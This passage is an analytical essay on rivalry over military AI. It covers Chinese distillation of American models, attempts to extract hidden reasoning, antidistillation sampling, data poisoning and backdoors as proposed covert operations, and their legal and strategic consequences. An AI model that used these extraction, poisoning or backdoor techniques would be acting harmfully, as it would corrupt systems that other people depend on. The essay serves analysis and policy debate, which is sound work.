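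DeepSeek measured the effect with its own model, R1, in a January 2025 paper. It trained an open model with 32 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen family, on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. The Qwen model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1 percent and R1 scored 71.5 percent. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the model solved only 47.0 percent of the mathematics problems. DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, whereas American companies now partly hide their models' reasoning from customers.

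Distillation teaches a student model only what appears in the teacher model's outputs. Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on ChatGPT's replies copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but barely narrowed the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. Distillation also requires computing power to train and run the student model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that restricting chips therefore limits copying too. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which has long supported export controls, but the premise that distillation requires computing power is sound.

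A distilled model also doesn't inherit the safeguards of the model it copies. Claude refuses many requests for help with weapons, and Anthropic warns that a model distilled from it won't have the same protections. This makes the distilled model more useful to a military buyer, who wants help with those requests. Anthropic also reports that in its experiments, distilled models gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly touched those subjects, but it gives no figures.

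A distilled model can also serve as the substitute in a transfer attack, much as Papernot's did. Claude powered Maven's language functions, so a rival could have used a close imitation of Claude to practice attacks on part of an American military system. No public evidence suggests that a rival has done this.

### The dispute over copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. It based its attributions on internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI told a House committee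 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, and Google documented similar attempts on Gemini, according to Just Security.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum to government departments that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Asia Times quotes him as acknowledging that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to ASIS International, he complained that they can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that the copiers can deliberately strip out security protocols. On 22 April, a House committee had advanced a bill to list and sanction the companies responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to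 Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reports.

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of copying American models on a huge scale. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) to the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of it, but they did not claim that Beijing had ordered the copying.

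Part of the agencies' case against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek copied 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the dates they give for the copying would still be wrong. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the copied data. DeepSeek's paper had already said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

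Anthropic published new counts the same month. The table gives the exchanges with Claude that it attributed to each company in its two reports.

| Company | February report | September report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
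| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

These numbers overstate how much training material the companies collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed their own customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had. Still, DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to produce its strong 32-billion-weight student model, so even a small usable share of these totals could matter.

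The agencies and Anthropic give different accounts of which models Moonshot took data from. The agencies claim that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and the White House had made a similar accusation in July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Anthropic's description of Moonshot's campaign names only Opus, an older line of models. The government may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but outsiders can't check either account against the original logs.

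American companies also routinely distil their own models into smaller versions, and Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Kratsios therefore objects only to distillation that is large-scale, covert and aimed at proprietary technology.

### Users linked to Chinese military research

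Anthropic also reports that people it links to China's armed forces used Claude directly. One of them built about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The software calculated the range of an opponent's radars, ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming flights over campaigns lasting several days. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including Patriot missile batteries and a command bunker.

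Anthropic judges that this person is a defence researcher in China, because account data and material flagged by its safeguards pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). This is one company's attribution, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* points out that Anthropic does not claim the PLA itself used Claude. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and that China opposes smears, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

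Another user in China researched a foreign microwave weapon designed to stop drone swarms. According to Anthropic, he tried to identify a key component and its supplier so that others could copy the weapon and develop countermeasures. If so, he was seeking the same two advantages that stealing a model would provide, but entirely through public sources.

These users also took a risk, since an American company could read their work and cut them off. The person who built the air-defence software had connected it to a second model on an internal network, which may have been a precaution. Others took the same risk unknowingly. Anthropic says that a user probably affiliated with the PLA was using what he thought was Moonshot's Kimi when he submitted surveillance data on one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. Moonshot passed the data to Claude.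 DeepSeek similarly passed on working passwords for a Russian government database, from someone handling data for an agency tied to the defence ministry. If these accounts are right, companies that copied Claude also exposed Chinese and Russian security data to Anthropic.

### Spoiling the copy

A developer that suspects copying can block the account, but the copier will open another. The developer can instead keep answering but make the answers less useful for training. The September advisory recommends doing this subtly. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the suggested methods include limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching correct answers by inconsistent routes, and switching suspects to a weaker model without telling them.

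Researchers have published more exact methods. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Savani and colleagues, in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), change those probabilities:

p′(token) ∝ exp( ln p(token)/τ + λ·Δ(token) )

Here p is the model's normal probability and τ controls how varied its replies are. Δ estimates how much a token would harm a student trained on it, and λ sets how strongly the teacher favours harmful tokens. Savani and colleagues estimate Δ on a stand-in student because they can't see the real one. In their tests, students learned noticeably less from the altered text, but a high λ also makes the teacher's replies worse for honest customers.

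Ding and colleagues took a gentler approach in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025). They removed the passages in which a model talks to itself and reordered its intermediate conclusions, leaving the information intact for human readers. A student model with 32 billion weights scored 46.9 percent on a mathematics competition after training on the rewritten text, compared with 54.2 percent after training on the original. Someone copying the model might well accept that loss.

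Copiers also adapt to developers' defences. Anthropic gives customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning and a coded reference to the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills after safeguards degraded the results. It then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which shows that one developer's defence can push copying onto its competitors.

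Giving worse answers to suspected copiers can also harm honest customers. Suppose 5,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. The provider would then give worse answers to 4,500 copiers and 4,975 honest customers, without telling any of them. A military contractor among those customers might build the bad answers into its own software.

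A government's request that companies do this fits the definition of undermining if it is meant to weaken a rival's models and those models serve the rival's armed forces. The tactic resembles data poisoning, except that the rival collects the bad data itself, against the supplier's terms. Errors that an American company puts in its answers could also end up in software that Americans download. Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and Axios reports that American businesses and researchers increasingly rely on open models.

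## What China, the United States and Russia plan, and what law allows

It helps to distinguish four kinds of evidence, because an army newspaper can print a scheme for poisoning enemy data that the army never adopts, and an army can buy jammers for reasons unrelated to AI. Doctrine is what a military officially teaches its forces about how to fight. Procurement is what it pays for, including research, and training is what its units practise. A confirmed operation is one that a government has admitted or outsiders have established with solid evidence.

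| Country | Doctrine | Procurement and research | Training | Confirmed operations against a rival's AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | A scheme in the army's newspaper, but no official guidance | Jamming, decoys, tools for finding backdoors | Drills with decoys and false signatures | None known |
| United States | Proposals by individual officers and analysts | Mostly research on protecting its own models | Tests of its own analysts and software | Export controls on chips; no known attack on a model |
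| Russia | A deception tradition older than AI | Unclear | Unclear | Jamming of drones' radio links, which is not an attack on AI |

### China's three targets

On 20 May 2025, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published an article on counter-AI operations. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) identifies the writers as Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. According to Defense One, the article describes three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. An attacker can corrupt data with junk, false examples and altered vehicle signatures. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit flaws in a model's logic, or that confuse the "reward" signal telling a learning system it is doing well, so that the system wastes time on fruitless searches. Missiles and cyberattacks can destroy computing power, and a flood of electromagnetic noise can tie it up.

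The article recommends hitting all three at once. One likely advantage is that each attack hinders recovery from the others. An army that finds poisoned images can retrain its model only if it still has a working data centre. An army short of computing power also has less to spare for checking suspicious data.

A 2024 study by PLA researchers applies the term "soft kill" to data pollution, "reversal", backdoors and adversarial attacks. The newspaper article uses the same term for overloading computers with noise, which takes far less preparation than a backdoor.

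Chinese interest in the subject predates the 2025 article. PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data are fragile when the data are poisoned, and described breaking into a potential enemy's systems as normal in war. PLA Daily (2021) predicted that data deception would be used in both peace and war, and that its targets would spread from people to machines. Its example was the deception before the Normandy landings, when the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to Calais for every one they sent to Normandy. Both articles mainly warned Chinese officers about the risks to their own side.

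The 2025 article may also be partly a warning, because ways to break an AI-dependent army could also work against China's own. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), cites a 2025 work by Kang and Li, apparently the same article, for the fear that enemies might attack China's computing centres or power plants.

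None of these articles is official doctrine. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had not released official guidance on its concepts for "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war fought with AI.

### What Chinese forces buy, practise and doubt

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, and for a library of jamming algorithms. Such tools could cut the links that carry data to an opponent's AI, but an army would want them even against an opponent without AI. Others were for defensive tools, such as software to detect backdoors in computer networks and a platform to deceive and trace intruders.

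None of those requests is for a way to poison or fool an opponent's model. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the collection contains only unclassified documents, and an army would be unlikely to invite public bids for a secret poisoning project. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were meant for experiments more than for equipping the whole force.

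Chinese companies also sell software for testing models against attack. RealAI's RealSafe, for example, automatically generates inputs meant to fool a model. Defense One points out that people who use such defensive products also learn how to attack.

The evidence on training is more direct. It includes the decoy exercise at Zhurihe and the drone regiment's drills with real and false targets. Chinese military writers also want officers to practise distrusting their software. In April 2025 the army's newspaper recommended adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which operators learn to spot the software's bad advice and overrule it. Follow-up articles proposed that instructors record when officers override a wrong algorithm and ask them why. These articles are recommendations, so many units may not train this way yet.

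Chinese officers and engineers also express doubts about their own systems. Bresnick examined 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. The writers worried about securing networks, collecting good data and building AI that commanders could trust, and thought the PLA's testing was not rigorous enough. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found fears that enemies would exploit backdoors or feed Chinese systems fake signals, maps and videos. Morris and colleagues describe complaints in the army's newspaper that many officers still rely on intuition, while others depend too much on automated systems. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper has also warned about AI that alters facts to suit its user's biases.

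These doubts are a reason not to treat the three-part scheme as a description of what the PLA can already do. Weak testing also leaves China more exposed to tampering by making it harder to detect, though an officer who distrusts the software is more likely to check its output. The writers may not know about classified progress, and censorship may hide the worst problems.

A People's Daily article of January 2026 concluded more confidently that AI-driven electronic warfare was moving from theory to deployment, according to a summary by Chinascope. That claim is general, and no known case establishes that China has attacked another country's military AI. The closest known cases are cyber campaigns such as Volt Typhoon, in which American agencies say Chinese hackers broke into critical infrastructure in the United States. Access to power and communications systems could help China disable data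 centres in a war, but it would threaten hospitals and ports just as much.

### The United States

The best-known American programmes are defensive. GARD studied how to protect models from deception, TrojAI searched for backdoors, and SABER is meant to assess the risk to battlefield systems. Defense One also cites guidance from the Pentagon's testing office on evaluating AI continuously, and an official directive on autonomous weapons. Defensive research can also help attackers, since a team that builds backdoored models to test a detector learns how to build them.

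In January 2026, the US defence secretary issued a new AI strategy. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, criticise it for concentrating on computing infrastructure and model development and for treating the contest as a race to use the most powerful model. They want the military to pursue "analytic superiority", which includes degrading an adversary's ability to build and use models. The offensive options they propose include infiltrating the systems on which a rival builds its models, poisoning its data and weakening the models. Goldman is a cyber strategist at the National Security Agency, so people in the government are evidently thinking about such operations. But the article is a proposal in a military journal, and Grossman and Goldman complain that no overarching concept of this kind guides American spending.

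The opinion article in C4ISRNET also calls for a doctrine that it implies does not yet exist. It proposes four approaches:

- polluting large language models;
- using Conway's Law, the idea that a system's design mirrors the organisation that built it, to find exploitable flaws;
- exploiting the biases of enemy leaders to degrade their AI;
- damaging the supporting hardware with radio-frequency weapons.

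Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, made the most explicit case for secret attacks when he proposed covert data poisoning in a June 2025 article for the Lieber Institute. He was then a graduate student at the Army's law school, and the article carries a disclaimer that his views are not necessarily the Army's.

The US government has openly restricted China's access to advanced chips, a form of undermining by denial, and advised American companies to give subtly worse answers to users suspected of copying their models. These measures are much better documented than any American plan to corrupt a Chinese targeting model.

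### Russia

Russia has shown in Ukraine that it is good at jamming drones, but jamming attacks a drone's radio link, not its AI. According to Grossman and Goldman, Ukraine began using AI to get around jamming in 2024, with drones that could lock onto a patch of pixels in the camera image. The operator chose a target while the drone was still outside the range of Russian jamming, and a vision model then steered it the rest of the way. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage by controlling its own drones through fibre-optic cables, which an enemy can't jam, but this did not harm Ukraine's AI.

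Two other cases come closer to one state undermining another's military AI. Russian intelligence may have been behind the theft of the drone vision kit, but the only evidence for this comes from Anthropic. A Moscow firm's leaked plans to influence chatbots are well sourced, but they concern civilian systems.

Russia also has a long tradition of military deception, known as *maskirovka*. Soviet theorists developed a related idea called reflexive control, which means feeding an opponent information that leads him to make the decision you want. Both could be used against software as well as people, and the tyres on Russian bombers may be an example. But neither this tradition nor these cases establish whether Russia has a specific doctrine, budget or training programme for attacking military AI.

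### Covert action under American law

Conti relies on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. Before authorising covert action, the president must find that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must also notify Congress, normally through its intelligence committees, and can't authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute.

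Conti argues that poisoning a rival's reconnaissance or targeting model fits this definition. An intelligence agency would lead, with technical help from the Pentagon. He cites the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as a precedent for this cooperation. But the government announced that raid within hours, while a poisoned model would have to stay secret for years to be useful.

Conti thinks a compromised engineer inside the rival's programme would give the best chance of success, though at the highest risk. He also suggests poisoning data gradually or planting a backdoor. As evidence of the opportunity, he notes that more than 90 percent of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay after graduating. That seems to be better evidence for his worry about American exposure, since people who stay in America are not working in Chinese military laboratories.

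Some operations might not need the procedure Conti describes. Title 50 excludes "traditional military activities" from covert action, and Congress decided in 2018 that secret military operations in cyberspace can qualify. The Pentagon could therefore argue that it may break into a network and poison data under its own authority, for example as part of an approved plan made in anticipation of hostilities. An engineer mislabeling images by hand would be harder to describe as a cyberspace operation, so Conti's preferred method would probably require a presidential finding.

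### Sovereignty and intervention in peacetime

American law can authorise an American official to act, but it can't make the act lawful under international law. Conti does not discuss sovereignty or non-intervention, the two main rules that a peacetime operation might break.

Governments disagree about whether sovereignty itself prohibits some cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study by international lawyers, concludes that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty even without physical damage if it interferes with functions that belong to the government. Its examples include changing data in a way that disrupts key national defence activities, and poisoning a targeting model fits that description well. Britain said in 2018 that sovereignty creates no separate rule against cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. In 2020 the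 Pentagon's chief lawyer said that state practice did not support a general prohibition on cyber operations in another country without its consent. China insists that sovereignty protects its networks, so it could regard an operation as illegal even if American government lawyers had approved it.

The rule against intervention is less disputed but probably harder to apply. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion over matters that a state may decide freely. Defence is clearly such a matter. But coercion usually means pressure to change a decision, and a government that doesn't know its military AI has been poisoned is not under pressure to change anything. Some governments define coercion more broadly, to include depriving a state of control over its own affairs. Under that definition, secretly changing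 what an army's software recognises could count as coercion.

Decoys and camouflage on an army's own territory raise neither problem, because the army changes only its own equipment. Refusing to sell chips also doesn't involve entering a rival's systems, although trade agreements may limit such refusals.

### When a poisoned model kills civilians

During an armed conflict, the law of war adds two central rules. Distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Conti accepts that these rules don't bind covert operations in peacetime. He still recommends that planners follow them, by poisoning only military systems and designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

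Suppose that in peacetime, country A pays a contractor to alter country B's training data by relabelling pictures of lorries under a certain kind of net as missile launchers. A hopes B will waste missiles on lorries. Two years later the countries are at war, and B's software flags a row of netted lorries as launchers. One of B's officers approves the strike, which kills 30 refugees sheltering in the lorries.

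A chose a military system, so it followed Conti's advice on distinction. Proportionality is much harder, because when A corrupted the data, it could not know where B would use the model, what else would be under such nets or how many strikes would follow. It also could not undo the poisoning once B had trained the model. A narrower backdoor, which makes B's model overlook launchers that carry a special mark, would be easier to defend because it creates no false targets.

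A also has a selfish reason to prefer the narrower backdoor. B aims its targeting model at A's side of the front, so the refugees are likely to be citizens of A or its allies. If the United States backdoored a Chinese model to detect launchers that were not there, the resulting strikes might kill Taiwanese or Japanese civilians.

B carried out the strike, so its responsibility comes first. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, even if its model has been poisoned. If the officer checked the available evidence and reasonably believed that the lorries were launchers, the strike may have been a tragic mistake but not a violation. B would have a weaker defence if it had never tested the model on netted vehicles, or if it had kept using the model despite knowing that someone had tampered with its data.

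A's responsibility depends on how lawyers classify the poisoning. If the intrusion violated B's sovereignty, A owes reparation for the injury it caused, though A would argue that B's decision to fire was the real cause. A might also be responsible under the law of war. The *Tallinn Manual* treats a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to kill or injure people, and A intended B's missiles to hit something. A could reply that it acted before the war began. That defense would be weaker if A activated a trigger during the war, because that would be a new decision made under wartime rules.

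Both states can be responsible for the same deaths. Criminal guilt is less likely, because the officer believed he was attacking launchers, and the contractor's employers wanted missiles to be wasted and did not intend to kill civilians.

All of this assumes that someone can prove what happened. The TrojAI researchers found that a weakness nobody planted can look like a backdoor. B might therefore fail to prove that it was sabotaged, or blame sabotage for a flaw caused by its own carelessness. Conti foresees that a rival could blame the United States for civilian deaths, and recommends careful targeting, ethical oversight and information operations prepared in advance. Those operations might protect America's reputation, but they would not settle whether it owed the victims anything.

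A could endanger civilians by making B's software mistake A's launchers for civilian vehicles. The law permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys, but it forbids killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to have protected civilian status. Lawyers could dispute whether that ban covers a disguise that works only on software. Whether or not it does, B's commanders might stop trusting the civilian label once they learned that their software applied it to launchers, and real civilian vehicles would then be in more danger.

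### The objection that rivals will do the same

One objection to covert poisoning is that it invites the same in return. If China discovered that the United States had corrupted Chinese targeting data, officials in China who wanted to poison American models would have a stronger case. The general law on countermeasures would give them only limited support, because secret poisoning fits its conditions badly. An injured state may take otherwise unlawful steps to make a wrongdoer stop, but those steps should be reversible where possible, and the state should normally demand an end to the wrong first.

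Conti accepts that adversaries could also use poisoning against the United States. But he argues that they are already developing such attacks, so the United States must prepare for them whether or not it carries out its own. He thinks defences are necessary but not enough, and that the military should pair them with a covert offensive doctrine. He concedes that poisoning could erode trust in AI around the world, but thinks protecting American troops justifies that risk.

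Conti's reply is persuasive on the need for defence. The Chinese articles show that PLA writers have considered data poisoning, and they would probably continue to do so even if America held back. But Conti gives no example of a rival poisoning an American military model. The articles don't show that China has decided to use the method, and evidence of an American operation might persuade it to do so.

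He also describes the United States as particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. If he is right, the United States could suffer more than China if the two countries poisoned each other's data. The United States could reduce its exposure by recording where its training data came from and checking outside suppliers, without poisoning anyone else's data.

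## How repeated attack and repair affect a rivalry

If two countries attack each other's military AI, as Conti expects, both will keep repairing their own. An army that finds a flaw in its system can retrain the model, drop a supplier or move the work to another data centre. Its rival then searches the repaired system for a new flaw. Zhang and colleagues carried out one round of attack and repair in their radar test, where retraining undid almost all the damage done by metal reflectors.

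Saltini points out that making AI more resistant to failure often lowers its performance, and that fixing one vulnerability may make others worse. Madry and colleagues' model classified 95.2 percent of unaltered photographs correctly with ordinary training, but only 87.3 percent after defensive training that made it harder to fool. An army that accepted the same loss of accuracy for better protection against attacks would misread about eight more images in every hundred when it wasn't under attack. A rival could therefore gain something without attacking, just by making the army fearful enough to adopt such training.

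A repair can also create a new weakness. Suppose an army retrains its model to reject inflatable launchers, and the model learns that a visible seam marks a fake. The enemy can then paint seams on its real launchers so that the model rejects them too.

Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarises work by RAND researchers, who expect the contest between hiding and finding to remain undecided. AI will help armies combine data from many sensors and find targets faster, but it can also help the other side organise more elaborate deception. The researchers advise the United States not to count on gaining an insurmountable lead by adopting AI first.

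Some attacks, such as missile strikes and radio jamming, still work after the victim has discovered them. But an adversarial pattern, a backdoor or a hidden way into a network works only until the defender fixes the weakness, and each use gives the defender evidence. A state that has found such a weakness must therefore decide when to exploit it.

### Using a weakness or saving it

Suppose, purely for illustration, that country A has found a pattern that makes country B's model overlook missile launchers. Each week there is a 3 percent chance that B closes the weakness. B might discover it, or might remove it by accident when it retrains the model or changes its cameras. The chance that the weakness still works after n weeks is

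S(n) = (1 − 0.03)ⁿ = 0.97ⁿ

| Time since A found the weakness | Chance that it still works |
| --- | --- |
| 4 weeks | 89% |
| 13 weeks | 67% |
| 26 weeks | 45% |
| 52 weeks | 21% |
| 104 weeks | 4% |

If A plans to attack in four weeks, it loses little by waiting. A government preparing for a war it hopes to avoid has no such date. Let q be the chance that war starts in any given week. The chance that war comes before B closes the weakness is

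P = q / (q + 0.03·(1 − q))

If the chance of war is 5 percent per year, or about 0.1 percent per week, P is about 3 percent. Saving the weakness then makes sense only if it would be at least 31 times as valuable in war as it is today. If the chance of war is 50 percent per year, P is 31 percent, and the weakness has to be only about three times as valuable in war.

Hiding launchers from a model does A almost no good while nobody is shooting at them, so A would probably save the pattern even at the worse odds. A way into B's network is useful immediately, because A can read B's files for as long as it stays open. A would normally start using it at once, unless reading the files made discovery much more likely.

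When fighting starts, B will probably check and update its models more often than in peacetime. If the weekly chance that a given weakness is closed rises from 3 to 30 percent, about half of A's saved weaknesses will be gone within two weeks. A therefore has a reason to use them all in the opening days. If B holds weaknesses in A's systems, it has the same reason, so both governments are under pressure to act quickly when they most need time to think.

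A can protect itself by collecting more weaknesses. With ten independent ones, it has about a 90 percent chance that at least one will survive the year, though on average only two will. To keep ten in stock, A would have to find about 16 new ones a year. The weaknesses may not be independent in practice, because one retraining could remove several at once.

The formula also gives A only the average odds that a weakness remains. A commander who planned around a year-old weakness would be wrong about four times in five, but testing the pattern on B's satellites to check would give B a picture of it.

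The 3 percent rate is invented, and nobody has published a real one for military AI. Ordinary software gives a rough comparison. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) studied more than 200 secret software flaws and estimated that they lasted 6.9 years on average. If flaws with that average life disappeared at a constant rate, about 0.3 percent would disappear each week and 87 percent would survive a year. Weaknesses in an AI model could have shorter lives, because retraining changes all of the model's weights at once, but an attack on one version may also work on the next.

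### Three theories of a long contest

Cyber persistence theory describes rivals who never stop attacking and repairing. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett set it out in their 2022 book of that name. Networks keep rivals in constant contact, so each side can always reach some of the other's weaknesses. The three argue that threats of punishment do little to stop this, and that a state becomes safer by keeping the initiative, which means finding its own flaws before its rivals do and exploiting theirs. It gains mostly by taking things quietly, and keeps what it takes if the victim doesn't notice or decides not to respond. Goldman later co-wrote *From Data to Victory*, the article that proposes degrading adversaries' models.

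Lennart Maschmeyer is more sceptical about what such operations achieve. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that an operation that secretly turns an opponent's systems against it must trade off speed, intensity and control. An attacker who works fast has less time to learn the system, so the effect is likely to be weaker or less predictable. Aiming for a large effect makes the attacker more likely to be discovered or to damage the wrong things.

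Maschmeyer tested the trade-off on five major disruptive cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and found that it limited the strategic value of all five. Hackers spent months inside Ukrainian power companies' networks before they cut the electricity in December 2015, and engineers restored it within about six hours. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, had a much larger effect, but it also hit companies around the world, including Russian ones.

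Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay are more interested in what an attacker would choose to attack. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they describe machine learning as a way of making prediction easier, which makes the other ingredients of a decision, data and judgement, more valuable. A model needs data to predict from, and people need judgement to decide what the prediction is for and which mistakes are tolerable. A model can estimate with 80 percent confidence that a vehicle is a launcher, but someone has to decide whether that is enough to fire beside a school. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect rivals to attack data and judgement. They also expect wars with AI to involve confusion and organisational friction, and doubt that such wars will be quick and decisive.

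No attack on a military model has been publicly confirmed, so the theories have to be compared on related cases. The copying of American language models looks much as persistence theory would predict. The copiers that Anthropic described kept adapting to its new models and safeguards, and neither threats nor repairs ended the contest.

Sabotage looks more like Maschmeyer's cases. A saboteur usually needs a particular failure at a particular moment, whereas a copier can fail thousands of times and still benefit from the requests that work. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted could not guarantee such a failure, and Stuxnet caused a delay at best, after a great deal of preparation. Saboteurs also have little control over side effects. Homeland Security News Wire warns that poisoning data to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses and civilian harm, because armed forces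 increasingly mix their own data with commercial and public sources.

The idea of constant contact also does not describe a targeting model on a closed network well, so persistence theory fits the commercial parts of a system like Maven much better than the classified parts.

AI may loosen Maschmeyer's trade-off. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) writes that cyber operations have rarely had large and lasting effects because attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts. He argues that AI agents will mainly relieve the shortage of experts. That would make operations faster and more numerous, but it would largely leave the problem of control unsolved, because an attacker with many agents may still not know what else uses the data it has poisoned. The RAND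 researchers whom Homeland Security Newswire summarises think AI could strengthen cyber defence in the long run by helping defenders work at a scale they can't manage now.

Expert opinion gives Goldfarb and Lindsay some support. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports on interviews and a closed workshop in Washington, held for a study with NATO's chief scientist. The experts ranked people as the most vulnerable component of military AI, because attackers can trick them and they lose skills as they hand over tasks. Data and algorithms came next, and computing power was the least vulnerable. Yet the most damaging attacks on AI infrastructure so far were Iran's strikes on data centres, which hit computing power. The ranking may reflect how often an attack would work more than how much it would destroy.

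### When commanders stop trusting the software

Losing confidence in a model can create a lot of extra work, even if the model still functions properly. Suppose a targeting cell of 20 people, like the one Probasco described, receives 1,000 detections a day, and the army then finds that an intruder had access to the model's training data. If checking one detection by hand takes ten minutes, checking a day's detections takes about 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. The cell would have to double in size, ignore most of the detections, or trust a model it has reason to doubt.

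Creating doubt can be much easier than removing it, because an intruder only has to leave credible traces, while the defender has to show that nothing is wrong. The TrojAI teams could not show that with certainty.

Spreading doubt conflicts with deception, though. A backdoor is useful only while the enemy trusts the model, so a state that reveals an intrusion to spread doubt gives up the chance to exploit it secretly. Doubt can even improve the enemy's army, if officers who trusted the software too much begin to check its output and catch ordinary mistakes.

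In the best-known nuclear false alarm, just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched a missile, and then that more had followed. According to RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Increase the Risk of Nuclear War*, the screen showed the warning as highly reliable. But Petrov knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service only months earlier and that it had glitches, and he reported a false alarm.

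Petrov's distrust of the warning system was safe because the system had falsely reported an attack. Distrusting a warning system is much more dangerous when it correctly reports that there is no attack.

Suppose B notices that A's forces have gone silent on the radio and puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent. B's warning system shows nothing. If B believes that the system would detect 99 percent of attacks and assumes that it never gives false alarms, the chance that A is attacking falls to

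0.10 × 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 0.0011

or about one in 900. Now suppose B has learned that A tampered with the system, and thinks it would detect only half of attacks:

0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 0.053

That is about one in 19. The screen shows the same thing in both cases, but B has much more reason to put its forces on alert in the second. If A was not planning an attack, it has given up its best evidence of that.

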